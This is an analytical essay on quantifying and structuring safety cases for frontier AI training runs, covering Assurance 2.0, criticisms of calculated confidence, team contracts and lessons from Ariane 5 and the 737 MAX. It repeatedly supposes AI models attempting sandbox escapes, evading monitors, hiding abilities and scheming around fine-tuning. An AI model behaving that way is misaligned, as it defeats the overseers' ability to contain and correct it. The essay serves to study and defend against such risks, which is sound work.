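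The more steps an argument has, the more chances there are for a mistake. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create matter capable of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that the argument was unsound would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

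The argument did turn out to be flawed, because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held. This is a good reason not to assume that harm is likely whenever a safety argument is unsound.

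Ord and colleagues consider the probability of harm given an unsound argument the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The company could start by asking which barriers a flaw would disable. With the ordinary figures from the four-team example, the risk per run is 0.0038 if the sandbox is certain to fail, 0.0095 if the model is certain to make an attempt, and 0.19 if both are certain. A value of 0.05 is therefore about right if a quarter of serious flaws would undermine both alignment and containment. Security staff who have investigated past incidents are probably the best people to judge this, because they have seen which barriers fail together. They would still disagree widely, so the company should report a range. If the probability of harm given an unsound argument is 0.005, the total probability of harm is 0.0030, and if it is 0.5, the total is 0.028.

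The company can also reduce the problem by making a second argument that does not depend on the first. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would decay at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For the training run, a second argument might be that the model lacks the skill to do serious damage even if nobody stops it. If this argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, independently of the first, the chance that both are unsound is 0.5%, and the contribution from unsoundness falls from 0.0025 to 0.00025. Independence is hard to achieve when the same staff and tests support both arguments.

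### Ten claims at 95%

A company can also estimate the chance that its argument is sound from its confidence in the individual claims. Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true, and the company is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence in all ten together is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the company does not know how the ten claims depend on each other, its confidence that all of them are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no two claims are ever false together, because the ten 5% doubts then add up to 50%, and 95% if the claims are either all true or all false. To be 95% confident in ten independent claims at once, the company would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

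Dependence between claims makes an argument more likely to hold, although dependence between barriers makes harm more likely. The argument needs every claim to be true, so it is stronger if the claims would fail together than if each could fail separately. But when such an argument does fail, many of its claims fail at once, which makes harm more likely.

A system may be safe for reasons outside the argument, so 60% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 40% chance of harm. If the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and the probability of harm if it is unsound is 0.05, the formula gives a risk of about 0.022 per run, four times the risk at 95% confidence.

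### Assurance 2.0 step by step

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, sets out the version researchers have since tried on frontier AI.

People writing a safety case begin with the claims. As far as they can, they write each step so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. This usually requires a side-claim, which states the condition that makes the step work. For example, the containment team's clean trials need the side-claim that the test copy of the sandbox has the same configuration as the original. A reviewer who sees that condition written down is more likely to ask about it.

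They then weigh each piece of evidence by how much it changed their confidence in the claim. If they were 94% sure before a test and 95% sure after it, the test contributed very little, even though 95% is high. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would have been unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first. Once the evidence for a claim is strong enough, they treat the claim as true in the logical argument.

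Next, the authors and their critics search for defeaters. A defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, that its evidence is unreliable, or that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The authors can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a residual doubt after assessing its risk. They aim for a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. That is a high standard for AI models, because their developers keep finding behaviour they did not expect.

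The authors put probabilities on the claims only after all this, if at all. They start with the leaf claims and work upwards. In the 2022 version, they could either multiply their confidence in the supporting claims, which treats the claims as independent, or add up the doubts, which gives the lowest confidence compatible with the inputs.

### A trial on a cyber safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the 2024 template's argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. The template gave no argument for the claim about novel attacks, and the paper expands that claim using invented details.

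Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The expanded argument therefore relies on the developer's speed as well as the model's limits, because the developer must notice a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. Another premise is that such an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time, because no novel attack in the past has done more in the week after its detection.

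The seven-day claim divides into three, each with its own evidence and side-claim. Barrett and colleagues gave them these hypothetical levels of confidence:

| Claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day after that | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

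Another side-claim is that each activity starts as soon as the one before it ends, with a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all the confidences gives 0.17 for the seven-day claim. If nothing is known about how the inputs depend on each other, confidence in the claim could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The lower limit is 0 because the doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, and the upper limit is the confidence in the weakest input.

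The two methods give closer results when confidence in the inputs is higher, but the confidence required is very demanding. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, whichever method it used. This claim is one fragment of a much larger case, so the full case would need even higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would switch off a profitable model.

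### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues tried producing such probabilities with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds. A copy that repeated its answer regardless of the discussion could therefore count for more than one that revised its answer because of it.

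The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans had more recent information. But the panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans', and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative.

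They then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters to the cyber case was justified. The panel put the chance between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including that developers have an incentive not to shut models down and that serious attacks may stay secret. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, each estimate had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

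Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as a strength, because outsiders could repeat the procedure and check the result. But 50 copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge, so they could all make the same mistake. The test on world events is also weak evidence that the panel can judge a particular company's shutdown procedure. The panel's seven high figures are so close together that they barely help a developer choose which defeater to investigate first.

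### Which doubt to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues propose a ranking with three stages. A developer should start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, and then take those that would force the biggest changes to the system or the case. It should rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence if someone refutes it) ÷ effort to investigate it.

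Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the developer can weight them differently. In the example, one defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, which casts doubt on detection within a day. It has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, for a score of 1.38. The other is that executives under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, a gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, for a score of 0.85, so the developer should look into detection first. These values are also hypothetical and did not come from the simulated panel.

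The score is rather crude. With equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects it, because the gains are about a tenth the size of the probabilities. Adding the gain to the probability is also odd, since the developer only gets the gain if the defeater turns out to be unjustified. It would make more sense to multiply the gain by the chance of refuting the defeater and divide by effort, although this gives the same order in this example.

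### What to show executives

The executives who decide whether to release a model may have little time or technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend one diagram, with a short written explanation, that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and the calculated confidence. An executive who sees good evidence but low calculated confidence could then ask why.

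They also advise developers to define terms such as "unacceptable risk" with a probability and a size of loss. Developers should describe a risk as a 10% chance that something will happen, because describing it as a 90% chance that it won't tends to make people more willing to take the risk. Developers should also test the diagram on the kind of people who will use it, without its designers present.

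They found it hard to quantify confidence credibly, and they agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the results are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute values. They still think the work improves a safety case, and they suggest that a detailed understanding shared by developers and regulators may be a more realistic goal than a trusted number.

They also suggest that a developer could argue only that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage, rather than that a model poses no unacceptable risk. A containment team might be only 60% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 escape attempts succeed, but 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 do. Management would then have to decide whether 1 in 100 is good enough.

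### The case against calculated confidence

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, is the most thorough criticism. *Safety Science* published a later version in 2017.

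They examined 12 published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities. Six used methods that distinguish disbelief in a claim from lack of knowledge about it, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' example and then altered it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. The other three did not really pass, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

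In some of the counterexamples, the overall confidence figure hid missing or contrary evidence. For example, if a developer has full confidence that it has dealt with 19 hazards and no evidence about a twentieth, a simple average gives 95% confidence, although the twentieth hazard could destroy the system. In other counterexamples, the figure depended on how the analyst had divided up the hazards. If the developer groups the 19 hazards under one heading, the average drops to 50% without any change in the system. Multiplying the confidence values avoids the first problem, because a single zero makes the product zero, but not the second. Splitting a claim held at 95% into two claims held at 95% each lowers the result to about 90%.

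Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the techniques gave correct answers. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they judged the same argument twice. That is encouraging, but the experimenters used the students' answers both to set up the technique and to test it, and the students may have been wrong. The evidence for another technique came from a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should use such techniques to help decide whether a critical system is ready for service until researchers have validated them further.

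Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both calculations always give very low confidence in the top claim and take almost no account of how the argument works. Adding a necessary check to a case lowers its score. Their new method takes into account what each claim is for. If testing and a separate analysis of the code both support the claim that a program is correct, together they can justify more confidence than either alone, whereas the old method multiplied the two confidences and got a lower figure.

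They say that the new method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, partly because they use it only on arguments that have already passed a separate check of their logic. This is a good reply, since a developer with no evidence about one hazard would fail that check before anyone calculated an average. But the reply does not provide the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, a comparison of the method's results with how systems actually turned out.

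### MIRI's complaint about missing numbers

Other critics want AI companies to publish more numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in which Collman, Rogero and Brewer give their own views. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None of the five policies stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it.

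Collman and colleagues object most to the policies treating test results as facts about the models. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it could only mean models that it had assessed as posing such risks. A dangerous model that passed the tests would get no extra safeguards, and none of the policies adequately allowed for that possibility. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. It also promised to make a convincing case that no threat it had left unexamined was a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that not understanding a danger is no reason to leave it out of the total risk.

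Collman and colleagues argue that a guess at the probability of disaster through unforeseen routes is useful even if nobody can calculate it, because a 20% chance calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. The guess would fill in the second half of Ord and colleagues' formula, and Collman and colleagues want companies to publish it. They also believe that honest figures would show continued development to be reckless. A reader can doubt that and still agree that a company should say how much risk it thinks its tests have missed.

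Some of the reviewed policies are now out of date, but the later versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not address the criticism either. When Anthropic changed the grade in August 2026, it did allow for doubt about its own argument, but it described that doubt only in words and did not put a number on it.

### What a poor number is good for

Graydon and Holloway's warning is compatible with MIRI's demand, because a company can publish a guess for others to criticise without treating a calculated confidence as permission to go ahead.

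The best defence of the exercise is that it exposes weak claims even when the final number is poor. In the cyber example, few people would trust the final 0.17, but the inputs show two weak claims, that detection happens within a day (0.6) and that a test of the shutdown procedure resembles a real emergency (0.7). A developer could act on both without multiplying the probabilities. Most of the benefit comes from making someone put a number on each claim and defend it, so a developer that lets a language model fill in the table would lose much of that benefit.

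A rough number can also be enough to reject an argument. Suppose the company's limit is 1 in 10,000 per run and it accepts that 5% of arguments like its own are unsound. The risk given an unsound argument then has to be below 1 in 500, or this part of the risk alone exceeds the limit. For the training run, even the optimistic guess of 0.005 (1 in 200) is too high, so the company would need a second argument or stronger evidence for the first, however low the calculated risk was.

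## Dividing the case among teams and keeping it valid for years

If the company wrote the safety case for its training run as a single argument, it would have to recheck all of it whenever a team changed its part. Aircraft makers had this problem when they began to design electronics with swappable computers and programs. A traditional safety case covered one fixed configuration, so each swap required a new case. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the case into modules that follow the boundaries between the system's parts. Each team argues for its own part and publishes an interface. If a change leaves the interface intact, the other teams don't have to revisit their arguments.

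The interface lists the claims a team supports, the evidence and context behind them, and the claims the team needs from others. To join two modules, an engineer matches the claims one team needs with the claims another team supports, then checks that their contexts agree. If one argument holds between 10 and 20°C and the other between 20 and 30°C, the company can't rely on them together, even if each is sound. The engineer records a successful match as a contract, so anyone who later changes a part can see which other arguments depend on it.

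### A contract between containment and monitoring

Hodge, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context*, give a useful form for the entries in a contract. If a stated condition holds, the component provides a stated property with a stated confidence. In their example, a pressure sensor is accurate to 0.1%, with 99% confidence, as long as the temperature is above −20°C. The containment and monitoring teams could write the following, again with invented numbers:

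| | Containment team | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantees** | At most 5% of serious attempts get out of the sandbox. Logs from every machine reach the monitors within 1 minute. | For at least 90% of escapes, an alert reaches the response team within 15 minutes. |
| **Assumes** | The sandbox has the configuration that the team tested. The model scores no higher on hacking tests than the one in the team's trials. Agents cannot exchange messages. | Logs from every machine arrive within 5 minutes. The model's written reasoning reveals its plans. The monitors are switched on. |
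| **Confidence** | 90% | 80% |
| **Evidence** | Staged escapes from a copy of the sandbox | Recordings of staged escapes |

Someone then has to write the integrating argument, checking that each assumption matches another team's guarantee. The monitoring team needs logs within five minutes and the containment team guarantees them within one, so that assumption is met. The alignment team has to accept or refuse the assumption about written reasoning. Whoever launches a run has to guarantee that the monitors are on, which they mostly were not during OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026.

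None of the four teams has promised that agents cannot exchange messages. An integrator who noticed this gap would have found one of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in, but could only notice it if the containment team had thought to write the assumption down.

Dag McGeorge and Jon Arne Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Their 2024 paper, *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, puts each match between two teams in its own small module. If the containment team starts sending its logs in batches every three minutes, both teams' arguments still hold, and the integrator only has to confirm that three minutes is less than five. If the delay grows to ten minutes, the match fails and the monitoring team has work to do. McGeorge and Glomsrud would let a company reuse a module without further checks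 as long as its assumptions still hold. This saves a lot of work, but it is safe only if the list of assumptions is complete, and they leave that judgement to experts on the system.

Contracts also leave a gap that the teams could easily miss, because each guarantee covers only the tested setup. The rushed change from the earlier example loosens the sandbox and cuts off some of the logs, so it violates the conditions in both contracts without either team breaking its guarantee. Yet about 94% of the risk comes from runs with a rushed change. The integrating argument therefore also needs a claim about how often the conditions hold, for instance that at least 99% of runs use the tested setup, and some team has to support that claim. Kelly makes a similar point about behaviour that arises only when parts interact, which he says needs its own modules because adding up the arguments for the parts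 will not cover it.

A group of British avionics companies, including BAE Systems, tried Kelly's method on an aircraft system in 2006. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the engineers struggled to fit everything into Kelly's contract tables, which had no place for the reasoning that connects one team's claim to another's. The engineers replaced each table with a short argument in the same notation as the rest of the case.

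Fenn and colleagues had more trouble with context. Teams from different fields rarely describe their assumptions in the same terms, so an engineer can't simply compare two lists. In one simplified example, the team responsible for the computers claims that programs in separate partitions cannot interfere with each other, but a note deeper in its argument limits the evidence to two partitions. Someone who read only the main claim would assume that it covered all of them. They left for later work the general problem of showing that contexts are compatible.

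### Parts built for an unseen use

Teams in a single company can negotiate their contracts, but a supplier often doesn't know where its product will end up. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, covers this case with a procedure called "safety element out of context". A microcontroller maker, for example, assumes what safety requirements a car will place on the chip and what the rest of the car will do, such as cutting the power if the chip stops responding. The company designs and tests the chip against these assumptions and gives customers a list of them. The carmaker has to check each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, either the chip or the car has to change, and someone has to work out what else the change affects.

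Hodge and colleagues faced the carmaker's half of this task in a laboratory at the University of York, where they used a commercial radio system to stop driverless factory vehicles from entering a danger zone. The supplier claimed that 98% of position readings were accurate to within 30 cm, so the researchers placed the virtual stop line 30 cm in front of the real one. But an earlier study had found that such systems became less accurate when objects blocked the signal, so a factory that copied the 30 cm margin without checking its own layout might stop a vehicle too late. The supplier can certify the device but knows too little about the factory to judge whether the whole operation is safe, so Hodge and colleagues assign that judgment to whoever integrates the system.

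A base model is an extreme case of an element out of context. The pretraining team can't know which tools, sandboxes and users later teams will give the model. The team could still hand over a list of facts such as which data it removed, which abilities it tested and in which settings. The next team could then check the list, as a carmaker checks the chip company's. The comparison fails in one important respect, because the chip company specified what its chip should do before building it, but nobody specified everything a base model can do.

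### From the model to its setting

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with the setting in which a system is used and works down to the models inside it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top module is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears the remaining risk. Below it is an argument that the system is safe in its setting, including the people who operate it. The lowest modules cover the models, with separate modules for those trained for a single purpose and for general-purpose models. Developers should be able to trace each claim about a model up to a harm that the system could cause.

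Their example from intensive care shows why this is useful. Researchers had trained a model to recommend sepsis treatment, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can injure a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. The researchers gave the model information about the previous change in dose and added a penalty for large jumps to its training, which cut the rate to 8%. They could do this because they had started from a danger to patients. The final rate was still nearly three times the clinicians', so a hospital would need other safeguards or a good reason to accept it.

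Habli and colleagues also argue that claims about dangerous capabilities often mix facts about a model with facts about the world. The claim that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon assumes that somebody wants to make one and can get the materials. The four-team calculation has a similar problem, because it counts every escape that nobody stops in time as harmful, although the harm depends partly on how well other companies defend their systems. If the case kept the two kinds of claim separate, the company could see which ones to revise when the world changes but the model doesn't.

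The BIG argument is a plan for organising a safety case. Its detailed examples are narrow systems, such as the sepsis model and a satellite that detects wildfires. For frontier models, Habli and colleagues mostly redraw Clymer and colleagues' argument families as a template. They call for case studies on real systems and acknowledge that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest things to do with a frontier model, given how developers build these models.

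### The whole life of a system

Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on release. They want the argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. They sketch how this could work for a model that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The model gets this ability from its pretraining data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant document from. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the risk that remains after each step. Before building a new type of model, managers could also ask whether its written reasoning would be harder to follow.

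They object to a proposal by researchers at AISI to write separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect all the others and a separate case could hide this. I don't think this objection rules out all modular cases.

This concern applies mainly when a company approves each stage's case separately. A pretraining module does little damage if someone maintains the argument connecting it to the later stages.

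AI developers have a serious objection to starting the safety case before training. Aircraft designers decide how much load a wing must bear before anyone builds it, but AI developers find out what a model can do mostly by training and testing it, and some abilities appear late. A pretraining team could not honestly guarantee in January that its model would be unable to find unknown flaws in a sandbox by June. A list of dangers drawn up in advance would probably omit some of the worst ones. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly on systems this uncertain.

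This is a good reason not to demand a full specification of a model's abilities, but a developer can still commit in advance to its own actions. Without forecasting those abilities, it could promise to test an intermediate version every week and to stop training if the model scores higher on hacking tests than the containment team assumed. The tests could miss an ability that develops between two of them or that the model hides. Even so, the containment team would know which model its estimate covers and when the estimate stops applying.

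### Ariane 5

Two well-documented accidents show what happens when an assumption stops being true and nobody checks the arguments that depend on it. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. The system's software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

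One calculation converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow. They protected four, leaving out the other three to limit the load on the processor and because they believed those values could not get too large. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

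The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required. The designers had expected errors to come from random hardware faults, and the right response to a random fault is to switch to the backup. The backup ran the same software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer treated an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the shutdown had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight because this had been a requirement for Ariane 4.

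In Hodge and colleagues' form, the contract would have begun "if the horizontal value stays below 32,768". Comparing that condition with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have revealed the problem. But the partners in the project had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no reason to make the comparison. The partners also hadn't tested the real unit in a full simulation of the flight. Kelly cites the accident as an example of how undeclared assumptions can cause failures when engineers reuse a component.

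Ariane 4's flight record was accurate evidence only for Ariane 4's trajectories. A failure rate based on it would have been worthless for Ariane 5, where the software overflow was certain. A second unit didn't help because it ran the same software, but an engineer who assumed the two units failed independently would have squared the failure rate. A containment estimate based on last year's model could go wrong in the same way, because that model's escape attempts may have failed due to a limitation that the next model doesn't have.

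### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Ariane's engineers, who moved an unchanged part to a new rocket, Boeing changed the part itself during development, and some of the assessments that relied on the old version were not updated. The 737 MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led to the design of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

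Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft's angle to the airflow and its acceleration were both high. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the condition on acceleration, so one faulty angle sensor could now set it off. The system could also activate again after the pilots corrected it, so the total movement could be much greater than 2.5 degrees. A faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

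At least three assessments depended on how much MCAS could do. The first assessed how severe a malfunction would be. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". Regulators tolerate roughly one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, and relying on a single sensor can be acceptable. For a catastrophic failure, the limit is one per billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. The choice of category therefore affected the design. The *Seattle Times* reported that the safety assessment Boeing gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still used the 0.6-degree limit for MCAS.

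The second was Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly within seconds. In the accidents, they also faced several other alarms from the same faulty sensor. The third was the decision on what pilots had to learn. According to Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but Boeing misled the FAA group that set the training requirements. Airlines' manuals didn't mention the system.

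After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), carried out by its own experts, NASA and regulators from other countries. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how information about MCAS reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see the effect of the whole system. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes a passage saying that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. The description Boeing submitted also lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down (AviationPros, *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*). Like Ariane's engineers, Boeing had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough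 whether they suited the new one.

A set of contracts would have listed everyone who relied on the limit of 0.6 degrees. When Boeing raised the limit, the severity category, the assumption about pilots and the training decision would all have come up for review. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep pilot training short and could still have approved the old conclusions, but someone would have had to do so knowing that the limit had changed.

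### Claims that reopen

Contracts help when somebody reports a change, but a model can also start behaving differently when nobody has decided to change it. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers update with evidence from the system in operation. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) points out that the early work did not explain how to choose the measurements, how to link a bad result to the case, or what to do about it.

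UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, offers a partial answer, the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement attached to a particular claim, and engineers have to reopen the claim if the measurement crosses a threshold. In 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI. They proposed software that links claims to these indicators and partly automates revising the case, and demonstrated it on the 2024 template for cyber risks. They emphasised that the first version of the argument still has to be right, particularly for the most severe harms, since updates may come too late.

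The containment team could name three events that would make it reopen its claim that at most 5% of serious escape attempts succeed: a real escape, a change to the sandbox, or too many successes in staged attempts by a new model. Suppose the team stages 60 attempts with each new model and reopens the claim if seven or more succeed. If the true rate is still 5%, the team will reopen the claim by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 20%, the team will miss the change about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

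Researchers disagree about how crossing a threshold should affect a claim. One approach treats the claim as refuted until someone produces new evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead adjusts the confidence in the claim, up or down, as results come in. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the containment team was 90% sure that the new model's escape rate was 5% and thought it would otherwise be 20%. By Bayes' rule, seven escapes in 60 attempts should reduce its confidence only to about 83%, but ten should reduce it to about 4%.

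Gradual updating makes better use of the evidence, but it also makes it easier for a team to explain away a bad result. When severe harm depends on a claim, suspending the claim after seven escapes seems wiser. Suspension usually means a delay while the team runs more trials, which will soon show whether the alarm was false.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the work that each update creates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that finds the parts of a case affected by an update or a persistent alert and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. In *ACCESS* (2024), engineers choose which parts of a case are re-evaluated automatically while the system runs. The evaluation only reports whether the case is still valid and never takes control of the system.

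Most of this work concerns vehicles and robots, and public examples from frontier AI developers are hard to find. OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes of a serious alert is a trigger, but it applies to a run, not to a claim in a safety case. Anthropic came closer when it raised its risk grade in August 2026, but it did so through a staff review, not a threshold set in advance. A threshold might not have prompted the change any sooner, because for months nobody had noticed the incidents behind it. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) identifies a more general difficulty, that engineers need continuing reasons to trust the measures that keep a system safe. For example, a trigger based on the monitors' alerts will not fire while the monitors are off.

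### When a new model breaks a guarantee

Suppose the company now trains a more capable model, and 12 of 60 staged attempts get out. The containment team raises its estimate for ordinary runs from 0.05 to 0.2. If nothing else changes, the probability of harm in an ordinary run becomes

0.02 × 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.00076,

four times the original 0.00019. But 1% of runs still have a rushed change, and each of those carries a risk of 0.275. The system estimate is therefore

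0.99 × 0.00076 + 0.01 × 0.275 = 0.0035,

compared with 0.0029 before. One of the three barriers after an attempt has become four times as likely to fail, and the total risk has risen by only 19%.

The new model may add more risk than this calculation shows. The calculation keeps the sandbox's failure rate after a rushed change at 0.5, but a more capable model would probably escape more often in that case too. If that rate rises to 0.8, the total becomes 0.0052. The monitoring team's figure also comes from trials with the old model, and a model that is better at escaping may be better at avoiding detection. The trigger for reopening the containment claim should therefore also reopen the monitoring claim.

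| What changes | Risk in an ordinary run | Risk over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00019 | 0.0029 |
| Containment fails in 0.2 of attempts instead of 0.05 | 0.00076 | 0.0035 |
| The same, and monitoring misses 0.4 of escapes instead of 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0046 |
| Only the share of runs with a rushed change, from 1% to 2% | 0.00019 | 0.0057 |

The last row is the most worrying for a company that has attached triggers only to the four teams' estimates. If rushed changes become twice as common, the total risk nearly doubles, but every team's figure for ordinary runs stays the same and no trigger goes off. The company needs a separate trigger for rushed changes, such as a count of the runs that started without a configuration check.

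Thresholds also need revising when the company fixes its largest problem. Suppose it reduces rushed changes to one run in 5,500, the rate that would use up half of a limit of 1 in 10,000. The total risk with the old model would be about 0.00024. The same rise in containment failures, from 0.05 to 0.2, would now more than triple the total risk, to about 0.00081. The company could have argued before the fix that the sandbox was not its most urgent problem, but now it would have to improve the sandbox before training the new model.

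## Who answers for the estimate

Before the company trains its more capable model, somebody has to tell management that the sandbox now fails in 20% of serious attempts instead of 5%. Somebody has to recalculate the total, and somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. A company can easily leave one of these jobs unassigned.

The producer of an estimate is whoever worked it out, such as the engineer who staged the 60 escape attempts. The owner keeps it correct by knowing the conditions under which it holds, hearing about changes to the sandbox, and withdrawing the figure when it is no longer true. One person can do both jobs, but that person may leave. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, had left the company by October 2026. If anyone still relies on those reports,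 somebody else has to answer questions about them. Ownership should therefore belong to a post, and a named person should always hold that post.

The integrator combines the component estimates into the system estimate. Most of this work is finding the assumptions behind each figure, such as whether the monitoring team measured its misses on real escapes or on planted actions that were easier to spot. The approver either accepts the residual risk and lets the run start, or refuses. An approver needs the authority to delay the run and the money to fix what is wrong with it.

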